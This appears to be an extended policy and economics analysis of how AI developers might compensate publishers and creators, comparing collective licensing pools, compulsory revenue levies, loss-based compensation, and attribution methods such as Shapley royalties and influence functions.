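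Publishers can join for free, keep their existing contracts and choose which licences to accept. Boyden said in April that a publisher could join one month and leave the next. The collective keeps part of the money for salaries, offices and technology, as ASCAP does. The Japanese trade report *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026) puts these running costs at 10% or less.

RSL Collective first promised, in *Fair Compensation for Publishers and Creators*, a royalty each time a work helped generate an output. Yahoo instead pays a blanket fee that depends on "demand-side revenue", according to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. Leeds would not disclose the amount. A price per retrieval would give Yahoo a reason to avoid lookups, but under this fee Scout can consult another licensed article without directly adding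 to Yahoo's bill. Yahoo does have to decide which of its revenue comes from Scout, the same difficulty that arose with Spotify's bundle.

Leeds also said that the percentage rises with the licensee's revenue, so that new companies can afford to enter. If, for example, the rate were 5% on the first $10 million of revenue and 15% on anything above that, a start-up earning $2 million would owe $100,000 and a company earning $100 million would owe $14 million. If the higher rate instead applied to all revenue once a company passed $10 million, growing from $9.9 million to $10.1 million would raise the bill from $495,000 to about $1.5 million, which would give a company just below the threshold a reason to delay growth.

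Yahoo is a promising first customer but not a typical one. It supported RSL from the start and had a representative on the standard's steering committee. It also appears among the publishers that the collective represents, so it may get back some of what it pays. A licence with a developer that owns no publishing business would be better evidence that the model can spread.

### Three ways to divide a pool

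Suppose a developer earns $1 million a month and pays 10% of it to a pool. The organisation keeps $10,000 of the $100,000 for its costs and has $90,000 to divide among three members. The members are a newspaper with an archive of 900,000 articles, a recipe site with 90,000 pages and a newsletter on energy prices with 10,000 articles. That month, the developer's chatbot uses the newspaper's articles 50,000 times, the recipes 10,000 times and the newsletter 40,000 times.

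| Rule | Newspaper | Recipe site | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Share of works supplied | $81,000 | $8,100 | $900 |
| Share of measured use | $45,000 | $9,000 | $36,000 |

The newspaper receives the most when members split the pool by number of works, the newsletter when they split it by uses, and the recipe site when they split it equally. The developer pays $100,000 in every case, but the choice of rule still affects it, because members who do badly may withdraw their works. A newspaper whose works account for half of all uses is unlikely to accept a third of the money if its contract allows it to negotiate alone.

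Members can also manipulate each rule. Under equal shares, the newspaper could register ten of its sections as separate members and receive $75,000. Under a count of works, the newsletter could upload a million AI-generated articles and raise its payment from $900 to $45,450. Under a count of uses, extra pages earn nothing unless the chatbot consults them, although a member could still pay people to ask questions that lead to its site. Uses can be counted only for retrieval, so a pool that covers training needs one of the cruder rules or a method of attribution.

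The ILC counts uses but gives them different weights. According to Guaglione's account of the rules, quoted in Deck (2026), the weight depends on whether the AI product used the content for grounding, retrieval or display, and whether it credited the publisher. Content used only to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results displayed with credit to the Associated Press. In Google's pilot, by contrast, a page that Google consults afterwards to confirm a fact earns nothing.

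Weighting some uses more than others can change payments substantially. Suppose the pool counts a credited display as four times a fact check. Of the newspaper's 50,000 uses, 10,000 are credited displays and the rest are fact checks. All the recipe site's uses are credited displays, and all the newsletter's are fact checks. The newspaper still gets $45,000, but the recipe site's payment rises from $9,000 to $22,500 and the newsletter's falls from $36,000 to $22,500. A reader may value the newsletter's correction of a wrong price more than another pancake recipe, so these weights reward visibility more than usefulness. But credited displays are easier to verify because anyone can see them in the answer.

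None of these rules governs what a publisher passes on to its writers. In *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, Rijo (2026) reports an objection from University of Amsterdam researchers that licensing under the EU's text-mining rules pays rightsholders, who are not necessarily the authors. The problem is smaller in music, because songwriters are themselves members of GEMA and Stim and receive royalties directly from them.

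### How much pools might collect

On the day the ILC launched, the publishing analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, and that within three years this market could be larger than US display advertising. The firm started from the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and applied an economic model that uses scaling laws, the observed relations between the amount of training data and a model's performance. Yahoo was the only licensee the collective announced that day.

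Scaling laws can suggest what training data as a whole is worth, since a model trained on much less of it performs worse. They don't show what a developer would pay a particular pool, which depends on how much worse the model would be if the developer replaced its members' works with other text.

Boyden has called licensing a $100 billion opportunity for publishers. At Mather's percentages, AI companies would need revenue of roughly $290 billion to $670 billion to pay that much. Even the low end of that range is far more than publishers get today from their largest deals, so the $100 billion figure is probably an opening position in a negotiation rather than a forecast.

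### Works outside the pool

Several legal scholars doubt that licensing can cover enough of the material that developers use. Lemley and Casey argued in *Fair Learning* (2021) that developers cannot practically ask every owner for permission first, and that a duty to do so would skew their models toward the cheapest material. Matthew Sag, another US copyright scholar, argues that collective compensation cannot work at the scale of the internet. The International Center for Law & Economics accepts that pooling would avoid the prohibitive cost of negotiating with each owner separately, but it expects significant hurdles to remain.

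When one organisation acts for thousands of publishers, the cost of negotiating falls more than the cost of finding owners and paying them. If a pool collected $100 million and ten million people had a claim on it, the average payment would be $10 before costs, and many of those people would be hard to identify. Most forum comments and old blog posts have a legal owner, but few of those owners will ever authorise an organisation to license their work.

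The gaps also make the licence worth less to the developer. A radio station with licences from the main performance societies can play almost any song without fear of a lawsuit, but an AI developer that signs with the ILC can still face claims from every owner outside it. Some countries close such gaps by extending a society's licence to owners who never joined, usually with a right to opt out. The Nordic countries have long done this. Elsewhere, a society can license only the rights its members have given it.

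Supporters of pools reasonably reply that a licence can be useful without covering everyone. Organised owners with valuable works are the most likely to sue and also the most likely to join. This makes a partial pool sensible for news, academic publishing or commercial music. The argument is weaker for a general model that needs a very broad sample of human writing, and small owners can sue together through class actions, as authors did against Anthropic.

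According to ProMarket, US courts weighing fair use may consider whether a workable licensing market exists, so the feasibility of licences can help decide whether developers need them. Developers therefore have an interest in staying out of pools, since each developer that joins helps to show that licensing is practical.

### Competition law and unnecessary licences

Competitors who agree on a common price usually break competition law, and a collective licence sets one price for works that would otherwise compete. Under a 1941 settlement with the US Justice Department, the American music society ASCAP must license anyone who applies, and a federal judge can set the fee if the two sides cannot agree. In 1979 the Supreme Court held, in *Broadcast Music v. CBS*, that a blanket licence is not automatically illegal price-fixing. It reasoned partly that the licence gives users immediate access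 to the whole repertoire, which no single composer could sell, and it noted that broadcasters remained free to deal with composers directly.

The ILC's non-exclusive terms fit that reasoning, since Yahoo or any other licensee can also deal directly with a publisher. But those terms limit the ILC's bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes its price can sign the five publishers it most wants and ignore the rest. An exclusive pool would have more power over developers but run a greater legal risk, and so would publishers who agreed to withhold all their content until a developer paid. Large publishers also have a weaker case than songwriters for needing a pool, because many have already signed their own deals.

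Some publishers have so far cooperated without selling a joint licence. The BBC, the Financial Times and The Guardian helped found SPUR, a group that is developing shared technical standards and a licensing framework, according to the Reuters Institute.

In Europe, societies may be selling permission that nobody needs. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines the AI licences of Nordic societies under the EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management, which requires societies to negotiate in good faith and charge reasonable rates. She considers it clear that a developer needs permission to include protected works in an AI's output, but not for uses that a copyright exception covers. The difficulty arises when a single licence covers both. A university would pay too much, for example, if it paid for text mining that the exception for scientific research lets it do for free.

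A collecting society can sell commercial developers a permission they need if its members have opted out of the text and data mining exception. Otherwise, a developer may be paying mainly for legal certainty while the courts decide whether the exception covers AI training. That certainty has some value, but the society should not charge for it as though the developer would otherwise be infringing.

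### Who pays into the pools

Songfox and Yahoo are small next to the developers of the leading models. GEMA has had to sue OpenAI and Suno. When Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency was developing a collective licence for AI, Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* observed that the licence's success depended on AI companies signing up, which was far from certain. OpenAI maintained that it did not need permission to train on internet content.

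Pools have had more success with companies that use AI internally. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* reports that the royalties reaching smaller publishers come from corporate systems that retrieve articles to answer employees' questions, not from ChatGPT. Factiva, the news database owned by Dow Jones, has gradually signed up about 5,000 publishers for such uses. CCC's annual licence, which thousands of corporations buy, also covers some internal AI use, such as a retrieval system that answers business questions (CCC, *ACL Overview Sheet*, 2026).

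Differences between these customers and AI developers probably explain the gap. A drug company or a bank already buys licences for the articles its staff read, has lawyers who want its licensing in order, and can add AI use to a bill it would pay anyway. A developer that believes its training is lawful would be taking on a new cost, and a large one if it were a percentage of revenue. The companies that buy internal licences also retrieve identifiable documents, so the pool can count the documents used.

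In a resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to facilitate voluntary collective licences and to require full transparency from AI providers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. It also proposed that the law presume infringement when a provider fails to meet those transparency duties, unless the provider can prove otherwise. A developer with poor records would then have a reason to buy a licence, but one with good records and a strong legal defence could still refuse unless the law required payment.

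## Compulsory levies on AI revenue

Developers can refuse a collective licence and rightsholders can stay out of the pool, but a levy is compulsory for both. A legislature or regulator sets the rate, and developers may train without asking permission.

A compulsory levy on AI revenue resembles two older schemes. One is the US compulsory licence for mechanical rights. The other, which is the closer parallel, is a charge that Germany has imposed since 1965 on companies that sell recording equipment, because nobody could license every household that taped songs off the radio. The company pays on each device it sells, and collecting societies divide the money by approximate rules because nobody knows which songs the buyer copies.

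### Open Future's proposal

On 10 November 2026, the European think tank Open Future published *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), one of the most detailed plans for an AI levy. It is a discussion paper for a European Commission consultation and contains no draft legislation. Open Future argues that individual licensing cannot reach most of the content that models learn from. Deals happen between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, which leaves out smaller ones.

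A company would owe the levy if it commercially supplied access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever the company was based or had trained the model. Because a sale triggers the levy, Open Future, unlike GEMA, does not need to show that works remain inside the model.

The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that supply into a single EU fund. The paper does not set the percentage. In exchange, rightsholders could no longer use the opt-out in the EU's copyright directive to keep openly published works out of training.

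Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to institutions that look after public content, such as libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. The paper does not specify the size of either share. If the institutions received 30% of a €100 million fund, and authors and performers were entitled to half of the rest, publishers and labels would receive at most €35 million. The law would not allow anyone to waive their claim, so a publisher could not make a writer sign hers away.

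Three limits on the levy matter for the deals described earlier:

- Developers could release a model under an open-source licence without paying. The levy would apply only when somebody supplied that model commercially.
- Works behind paywalls or other access controls would stay outside the scheme, so their owners could still refuse or sell a licence.
- Retrieval would stay under existing rules, so publishers could keep charging for it.

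The paywall rule preserves some power to refuse, but many rightsholders could not use it. A news site that depends on search visitors cannot put everything it publishes behind a paywall. Music is a harder case because anyone can play a song on YouTube, but the site restricts downloads. A levy law would have to specify whether such a song counts as publicly available.

Open Future says it has not settled where to draw the line for open models or how to measure what it calls "deemed model access", but it regards both questions as answerable. Dividing the money may be harder. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, objects that an intermediary collecting the money would still have to track and value each use. It also warns that national collecting societies would set conflicting tariffs, which a single EU fund would avoid.

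### Mistral's call and the national proposals

One AI developer also supports a levy. In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, called for a charge on all commercial providers of AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. Agence France-Presse reported a rate of 1% to 1.5% of revenue, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. In exchange, developers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Developers and rightsholders could still sign licences.

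This would be a good bargain for Mistral. At 1.5%, a developer with €1 billion in European revenue would owe €15 million a year, far less than the $50 million a year that OpenAI pays News Corp alone. GEMA's 30% would cost the same developer €300 million for musical compositions alone. Mistral cannot easily match the licensing budgets of its American rivals, but under a levy every company would owe the same percentage of its European sales.

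Mensch's fund would invest in new content and support Europe's cultural sectors. A novelist whose books were used to train a model would therefore have no claim to payment for that use, though she might win a grant for her next book. Open Future, which consulted Mistral while drafting its plan, would give her a legal right to a payment.

India has published the most developed government proposal, but it is not law. In December 2025 a committee convened by its industry department recommended a mandatory blanket licence for training, which Mondaq's *Mandatory blanket licence for AI training* (2025) describes as covering all lawfully accessed works. A developer would still have to buy a subscription to read a paywalled journal, but the publisher could not then forbid training on it. Developers would owe royalties only after commercialising their systems, according to TaxTMI, an Indian legal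 information service. A new body called CRCAT would collect the royalties. The software industry association Nasscom, a committee member, dissented and recommended a copyright exception with an opt-out. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* notes that the 1957 Copyright Act still governs training, and that a court hearing the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI reserved its judgment in March 2026.

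Paul Keller of Open Future supports the Indian plan's link to revenue, but in Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* he criticises the plan for staying tied to copyright. He wants some of the money to reach contributors such as Wikipedia and libraries, as he had argued the year before in *Beyond AI and copyright*.

Australia is moving toward compulsory payment, though it has not chosen a method. On 24 November 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to collect money from developers that train language models in Australia, and strongly penalising companies that don't comply. The committee did not explain how payment would work (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators’ work*). The government is still consulting and expects a draft law in early 2027. Both main political groupings support the change, but the music industry opposes it (Cedar News,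 2026, *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash*).

ASPI's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes separating permission from payment completely. AI companies would need a permit to access the Australian market, and creators would be paid from a separate fund modelled on the scheme that pays authors for library lending. Nobody would have to match payments to the works in a dataset, but a creator's payment would then depend little on whether developers had used her work.

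The UK government first preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, but most respondents to its consultation rejected this, according to its *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), an academic proposal, would instead make payment and auditable records conditions of selling AI in the UK.

### Peukert's welfare model

In *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a report for the European Parliament, the University of Lausanne economist Christian Peukert studies whether compulsory payment would leave society better off. He argues that copyright's purpose is to encourage new works, since paying for old ones cannot create more of them. His model therefore focuses on whether creators keep supplying new data.

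The model expresses the value of AI to its users as A = σ^γ × D × μ^m. D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers can use. μ measures freshness as the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that go out of date, and it cannot exceed 1. γ and m determine how much A falls when works are unavailable and when data is stale, respectively. With m at Peukert's default of 0.5, a one-fifth shortfall in new works lowers A by about 11%. Total welfare, the combined gains of users, developers and creators after costs, depends on the square of A, so it falls by about 20%.

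A royalty on AI revenue raises the price of AI but pays for new works. Once it has brought μ back to 1, a higher rate only raises prices and transfers money. The best rate is therefore the lowest one that keeps enough new works coming. Peukert compares four policies:

| Policy | Works developers can use | Payment | Total welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Rate set by a regulator | $98.8 billion |
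| Licensing market | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | All except those withdrawn | None | $73.9 billion |

Peukert describes these numbers as illustrations rather than policy advice. Under the statutory licence, users gain $96.7 billion, developers earn $2.3 billion and creators receive about $2.2 billion. Nearly all the creators' money covers the cost of making the extra works, so their combined net gain is $3 million.

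The best royalty in this calculation is much larger than Peukert's word "modest" suggests. If creators receive about as much as developers keep, the rate is roughly half of AI revenue, at least thirty times what Mensch proposed. The rate is this high partly because the calibration assumes total industry revenue below $5 billion. If revenue were ten times higher and new works cost the same, a rate of about 5% would raise enough. A regulator following Peukert's reasoning would therefore have to lower the percentage as the industry grew.

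The licensing market performs badly partly because its royalty is so high. Creators receive $32.2 billion and developers $1.3 billion, which implies that rightsholders take about 96% of AI revenue. No deal described in the earlier sections gives them a share close to that. Users are almost $42 billion worse off than under the statutory licence, mostly because the royalty makes AI expensive. A lower royalty would reduce the statutory licence's $14 billion lead over the licensing market.

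The case for paying creators rests on evidence that AI discourages them. Peukert cites four studies of stock-photo platforms, most of which found that contributions fell by about 20% after a platform allowed AI training or AI-generated images. None could establish why. One study covered Unsplash, where photographers mostly give their pictures away. Lost income is therefore unlikely to explain much of the decline there, and a royalty might not reverse it. If photographers stopped uploading because they disliked AI's use of their work, paying them without asking permission might not help.

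### Who bears the cost, and what happens if the rate is wrong

Peukert concludes that users pay most of the royalty through higher prices. His price formula can be rewritten as p = (1 − κ)A + κrp, where p is the price, r is the royalty rate and rp is the royalty on one output. Developers pass a fraction κ of that royalty on to users, and κ rises from 0 to 1 as competition increases. The published results imply that κ is about 0.99, so users pay almost all of the royalty.

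This finding follows largely from how Peukert wrote the formula. He treats the royalty as a fixed amount per output, but a percentage royalty falls when the developer lowers its price. His model also has no serving costs, and in the music generator example a revenue share had no effect on the price when serving was free. Peukert's conclusion probably still holds in a competitive market with real serving costs. In the same example, competition made customers pay all of a 30% share.

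Regulators are unlikely to find the ideal rate, so Peukert advises them to err on the high side. A rate that is slightly too high does little harm, because every work remains available and the only loss comes from somewhat higher prices. A slightly low rate is more harmful because it leaves too little money for new works, and the quality of AI declines. This advice applies only near the ideal rate. When rightsholders set the royalty that earns them the most, total welfare in his calculation falls to $63.6 billion, lower than under any of the four policies.

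Administrative cost also affects the ranking. Peukert assumes that collecting societies keep 10% of what they collect, the average for the 19 European societies whose figures he found. A fund with that overhead must collect about $2.4 billion to deliver $2.2 billion, and one with an overhead of 30% would need about $3.1 billion. Existing societies mostly pay owners who have registered, so an AI fund that had to find millions of bloggers and photographers would probably cost more to run. When overhead is high, the best royalty in the model can fall almost to zero.

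### Paying only for proven losses

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would also allow training without permission, but he would base payment on harm instead of revenue. Once a model was in use, creators whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover the profits they had lost because of it. Courts could no longer award fixed sums per work for training copies. Gans set out the plan in an October 2026 essay, "Permission to Learn", and Brinsa's *Involuntary Credit* (2026) gives a critical account of it.

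*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) assumes that the developer of a large AI model cannot negotiate with every copyright owner. Under that assumption, full copyright prevents useful training, while no copyright leaves creators unprotected if AI takes their customers. Compensating creators afterwards for serious losses can produce more total welfare than either policy, because the developer gets its data and creators can still expect a return on their work.

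Paying creators for their losses is very different from paying them for what their work contributed to a model. Under a loss-based system, an energy newsletter that kept its subscribers would receive nothing, even if its archive had made a chatbot much better. A photographer whose clients switched to AI images could recover her lost profits, however little her pictures had contributed to the model.

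Gans's model assumes that everyone can see each creator's loss after the AI launches. In practice, a novelist whose income has fallen would have to show that AI caused the drop. Suppose the threshold for a claim is $5,000 a year. A novelist who lost $4,000 would have no claim, and one who lost $20,000 would not bring hers if an expert witness cost $50,000. Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to collect. Brinsa's objection seems decisive for them, because the prospect of payment is supposed to keep them writing and to discourage developers from releasing harmful models. A levy collects the money without any individual claim, but it also charges developers whose models have harmed nobody.

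Timing is another risk. American courts could decide on their own that training is fair use, but only Congress could create Gans's right to compensation. If the courts did so and Congress did not act, creators would lose their claim over training without compensation.

Koboldt, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Gans's work to propose a levy that rises with the amount of training material a deployed model can reproduce. A developer could lower its bill by reducing memorisation, for example by removing duplicate texts before training. The levy would miss models that draw customers away from human writers without copying anyone's sentences.

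### Objections to a levy

The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, prefers the EU's current opt-out. Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, that the opt-out spares developers from negotiating for every item while leaving rightsholders in control of their works. He admits that it sacrifices some of the economic growth that unrestricted mining could bring, and that it works only if rightsholders use standard, machine-readable notices.

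Peukert ranks the same policy last because withdrawn works shrink the training data and nobody funds new ones. He assumes that opting out never leads to payment, but a publisher that has opted out can still sell developers a licence. Both arguments therefore depend on how many publishers could sell one. A large news group probably could, but a typical small website could not, so its owner would mainly use an opt-out to refuse.

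Another complaint is that licence fees may never reach authors. For example, a freelance journalist who sold all rights to an article for €400 has nothing left to license, so her publisher keeps the fee. *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration*, from the University of Amsterdam, considers whether EU rules encourage payments to individual authors as well as deals at industry level. It also weighs authors' income against society's interest in AI trained on a wide and unbiased range of material.

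Open Future's guaranteed share would address this better than a licence, because the journalist could claim it whatever her contract said. But publishers might respond by paying less for new articles, so she may gain less from the guarantee than the fund pays her.

Rightsholders' groups mostly reject levies because rightsholders would lose the power to refuse. In November 2026 the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members include film, music and publishing organisations, wrote to Australia's prime minister about plans it understood him to be considering, including statutory licences and licensing quotas. It predicted that the plans would give creators a tiny fraction of their works' value, end voluntary licensing and breach Australia's treaty obligations. The Australian music society APRA AMCOS stated its view in the title of a statement, *The certainty AI companies want is called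 a licence* (2026).

Large rightsholders have good reason to worry about the price. Few developers would pay News Corp $50 million a year for openly published articles that they could use by paying a 1.5% levy. Smaller rightsholders have less reason to worry. If five million people shared the €15 million from the earlier example equally, each would receive only €3, but most of them would have earned nothing from a voluntary licence.

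The treaty objection probably refers to the Berne Convention, which allows exceptions to copyright only in special cases that don't conflict with normal sales of the work or unreasonably harm the author. A government could reply that most works have no licensing market for a levy to disturb. That reply becomes weaker as licensing pools grow.

Payment also doesn't resolve the objection of an author who never wanted her books used to train a model. In the same week that the Australian committee recommended payment, the law firm Shine announced that it was investigating a class action against several major developers. Bansal notes that the two conflict, because a payment scheme assumes that training may go ahead, while the lawsuit would allege that training needed consent.

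### What counts as AI revenue

A levy's base determines who pays it. Suppose a start-up sells a legal assistant for €100 a month and pays €20 of that to the developer whose model it uses. If a 1.5% levy applies only to supplying model access, as Open Future proposes, only the developer owes it, at 30 cents a month. If it applies to every sale of an AI product, the start-up also owes €1.50, and the same €20 is levied twice.

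A levy charged only on model access would miss companies that use their models only in their own products, such as a search engine that writes summaries with its own model and earns money from advertising. Open Future's "deemed model access" is presumably meant to cover these companies by having the law treat them as if they had supplied access and charge them for an estimated amount.

A levy on revenue also misses free models that companies run themselves. A bank that downloads open weights and runs them on its own computers pays no one for access, so there is no revenue to levy. If the bank instead rented access to the same model from a cloud company, the cloud company would owe the levy. A 1.5% levy would hardly affect the bank's choice, but a 30% levy would give it a strong reason to run the model itself.

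Bundling AI with other products reduces the revenue that a levy applies to, just as Spotify's bundling of audiobooks reduced songwriters' royalties. Suppose a software company sells an office suite for €20 a month, adds an AI assistant and raises the price to €23. It could report €3 as AI revenue, or call the assistant a free feature and report nothing. Counting the whole €23 would apply the levy to revenue from spreadsheets that the company sold long before AI.

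One solution is to measure use. Developers already charge outside customers by the token, a fragment of a word. If the suite's users consume tokens that would cost €2 a month at the company's public price, the law could count that €2 as revenue. The company might cut its public price to shrink the levy, but it would then earn less from every outside customer. If a company never sells its model separately, the regulator would have to use a competitor's price.

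GPT-NL is a Dutch language model whose makers promise rightsholders half of its licence revenue. In Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, levy supporters note that this share will be worth almost nothing if the model cannot compete, which is a reason to base a levy on the revenue of many developers. If GPT-NL earned €200,000 a year, rightsholders would share €100,000. A 1% levy on €2 billion of sales by all developers would raise €20 million, and rightsholders would not have to guess which model would succeed.

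### Leaving the market

Developers can easily move training, so a levy on training in Europe would encourage them to train elsewhere. A levy on European sales would apply wherever they train, so they could avoid it only by giving up their European customers.

At a low rate, no profitable developer would withdraw from the EU. Suppose a company earns €1 billion there and spends €600 million on serving those customers. A 1.5% levy leaves it with €385 million, all of which it would lose by withdrawing. At unchanged prices, it would leave only if the levy exceeded 40%. Peukert's calibration implies a royalty of roughly half of revenue, which would drive this company out unless it could raise its prices. A developer that left would still have a model trained on European works, and European rightsholders would receive nothing from its sales elsewhere.

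Smaller countries have less bargaining power. A developer that would never abandon the EU might delay or skip a launch in Australia if complying with a separate national scheme cost more than the market was worth. National schemes are compatible if each charges only local revenue, because twenty countries that each took 1.5% would together take 1.5% of the developer's sales in those countries. If each took 1.5% of worldwide revenue, the developer would owe 30% of that revenue, and leaving some of those countries would become more profitable than staying.

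## Calculating each work's share of an output

Levies and collective licences set how much a developer pays, but most of them divide the money among owners by rough rules. Under attribution, each owner's share would depend on how much their works contributed to an output. Most attribution methods estimate how the model would have behaved without training on a given work. The most direct method is to retrain the model without that work.

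### Training models on different owners' works

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a payment rule called the Shapley Royalty Share. The rule applies a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among members who contribute unequally.

Suppose a model has produced an image x. For any group of owners S, let p_S(x) be the likelihood that a model trained on that group's works would produce x, and let p₀(x) be the likelihood for a model trained only on public-domain works. The value of the group's works is

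v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p₀(x)]

With logarithms to base 2, a value of 4 means that the works make the image 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. Owner i's Shapley value is then

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where n is the number of owners, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out owner i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size. In other words, φᵢ is the average gain from adding owner i's works, taken over every order in which the owners could join.

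If two owners have v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2 and v(A and B) = 5, A adds 4 when it joins first and 5 − 2 = 3 when it joins after B, for an average of 3.5. B adds 2 when it joins first and 5 − 4 = 1 when it joins after A, for an average of 1.5. A therefore receives 70% of the owners' money and B 30%. An owner whose value is negative, because its works made the image less likely, receives nothing.

A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one owner's works at a time from the full collection and credits that owner with the value lost. In this example it credits A with 3 and B with 1, which is not very different from their Shapley values. It fails when works overlap heavily. If A and B owned nearly identical catalogues, worth 4 whether used separately or together, removing either one would change nothing, so both would score zero even though the model needs one of them. The Shapley value gives them 2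 each.

The Shapley value requires a separate model for every possible group of owners. That means 16 models for four owners and more than a million for 20. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best when a few owners hold all the copyrighted data, since a small owner's share would be tiny and possibly little more than noise.

Several shortcuts reduce the computation. Wang and colleagues start from a model already trained on other data and train it further on each group's works, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. A developer can sample joining orders at random, though 100 orders of 20 owners could still take about 1,900 training runs. A newer technique, In-Run Data Shapley, estimates the values during a single training run. The developer can also score a random sample of outputs and apply the average shares to all its revenue, as long as the price of an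 output doesn't depend on whose works shaped it.

In tests with paintings by four artists and logos of four brands, an owner's share was highest when the image resembled that owner's works. When Wang and colleagues asked for a Coca-Cola logo, which was not in any of the four brands' data, the shares were almost equal. They consider this a good result because no owner gains unduly. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the whole sum is paid out even for an output to which no owner contributed much. A contract therefore also needs a rule for setting the total payment.

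Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest setting that total by treating the developer as one more member of the group, without whom the works are worth nothing. In the example, the developer would receive 53% of the revenue, A 33% and B 13%. The developer's share is exactly half when the owners' contributions simply add up, and more when they overlap. Owners would receive more under this rule than under GEMA's 30%, but the rule ignores the cost of computing, which the developer would have to pay out of its share.

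### Gradient-based scores

Influence functions use gradients to estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a work from the training data. A work's gradient has one number for each weight, showing how to change that weight to make the model more likely to produce the work. If training on a ballad pushes the weights in a direction that also makes an output more likely, the ballad gets a high score for that output.

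The simplest score multiplies the matching numbers in the gradients of a work and an output, then adds the results. Suppose a model has only two weights and an output's gradient is (2, 1). A march with the gradient (3, −4) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = 2. A ballad with the gradient (0.2, 0.1) scores only 0.5, even though its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the output's. Gradients are typically small for works the model has already learned well, because little is left to change, so these works can get low scores.

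A full influence function also corrects for the way the weights act together:

influence of work m on output x = g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(m)

Here g is a gradient and H is the Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of weights. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests music generators with up to 3.3 billion weights. The Hessian of the largest would have about 11 billion billion entries.

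TRAK and LoGra, the two methods researchers most often propose for royalties, avoid that calculation by compressing the gradients. TRAK uses random projection, which shrinks each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how the gradients compare. LoGra compresses the gradients separately within each layer of the model and replaces the Hessian with statistics of the training gradients. Both methods need the finished weights and the training works, so a songwriter can't check a score unless the developer provides access to them.

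*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply such methods to music generators. Its scheme, Generative Content ID, is named after the system YouTube uses to find copyrighted music in uploaded videos. It would divide each generated song's revenue among the training works that influenced it. A training work's influence score for a passage is the sum of its scores for the passage's notes, so the scheme still works if a customer sells only the chorus. On two models that write music as notes instead of sound, the scores correlated reasonably well with the results of retraining.

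### Resemblance and influence

Similarity scores can be calculated without using the model. Software turns the output and each training work into a list of numbers that describes how it sounds, then measures how close the lists are. A record label could do this for any generator whose outputs it can hear, even if the developer refuses to cooperate.

A song can resemble an output without having influenced it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, point out that a shared rhythm, harmony or playing style cannot prove that a developer used a particular track, because many other tracks have the same features. Works also often influence an output without resembling it. Deng and colleagues found that similarity identified the most influential works but matched influence poorly for the rest, and that some similar works made the output less likely. They conclude that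 similarity is a poor basis for royalties because it misses the many works that make a model useful but aren't recognisable in any one song.

Similarity is more useful for finding copies, although detectors vary greatly in accuracy. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at the music technology company Neutune, asked listeners to judge 171 generated instrument parts that at least one detector had matched to a training recording. The listeners confirmed 32 copies. Neutune's own detector did best, finding 29 of them, but it also flagged 30 parts that were not copies, so a scheme that paid for every match it made would have paid for a false one about half the time. CLAP, a general tool for comparing sounds, found one copy and responded mostly to matching timbre, the character of an instrument's sound. The listeners were three of the paper's authors, and 31 of the 32 copies involved recordings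 that the company had registered twice, so the test doesn't show much about how well the detectors find subtler copying.

A similarity percentage doesn't settle a copyright claim. Musicologize, a blog by a music expert, describes it as a resemblance score calculated without regard to which features the law protects. A court would still compare the two songs and set aside the elements that anyone may use. An advertising agency that paid attribution fees for a generated jingle could still lose a lawsuit over it.

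### Commercial tools

Several companies offer attribution to the music industry. Stim's licence requires developers to use outside attribution software, and SOCAN, the Canadian society for songwriters and music publishers, announced a collaboration with the supplier Musical AI in July 2026. Sureel, another supplier, promotes attribution as a basis for paying musicians. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* distinguishes attribution from detectors that only flag similar songs.

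Researchers have mostly tested published methods such as TRAK and LoGra rather than commercial attribution products. A collecting society that wants to know a product's error rate should therefore test it before signing a contract. For example, the society could have the developer retrain a small model without certain catalogues, then check whether the product predicted the result.

ProRata has an easier task because it only has to divide credit among the articles its search engine fetched for an answer, though even that division is an estimate.

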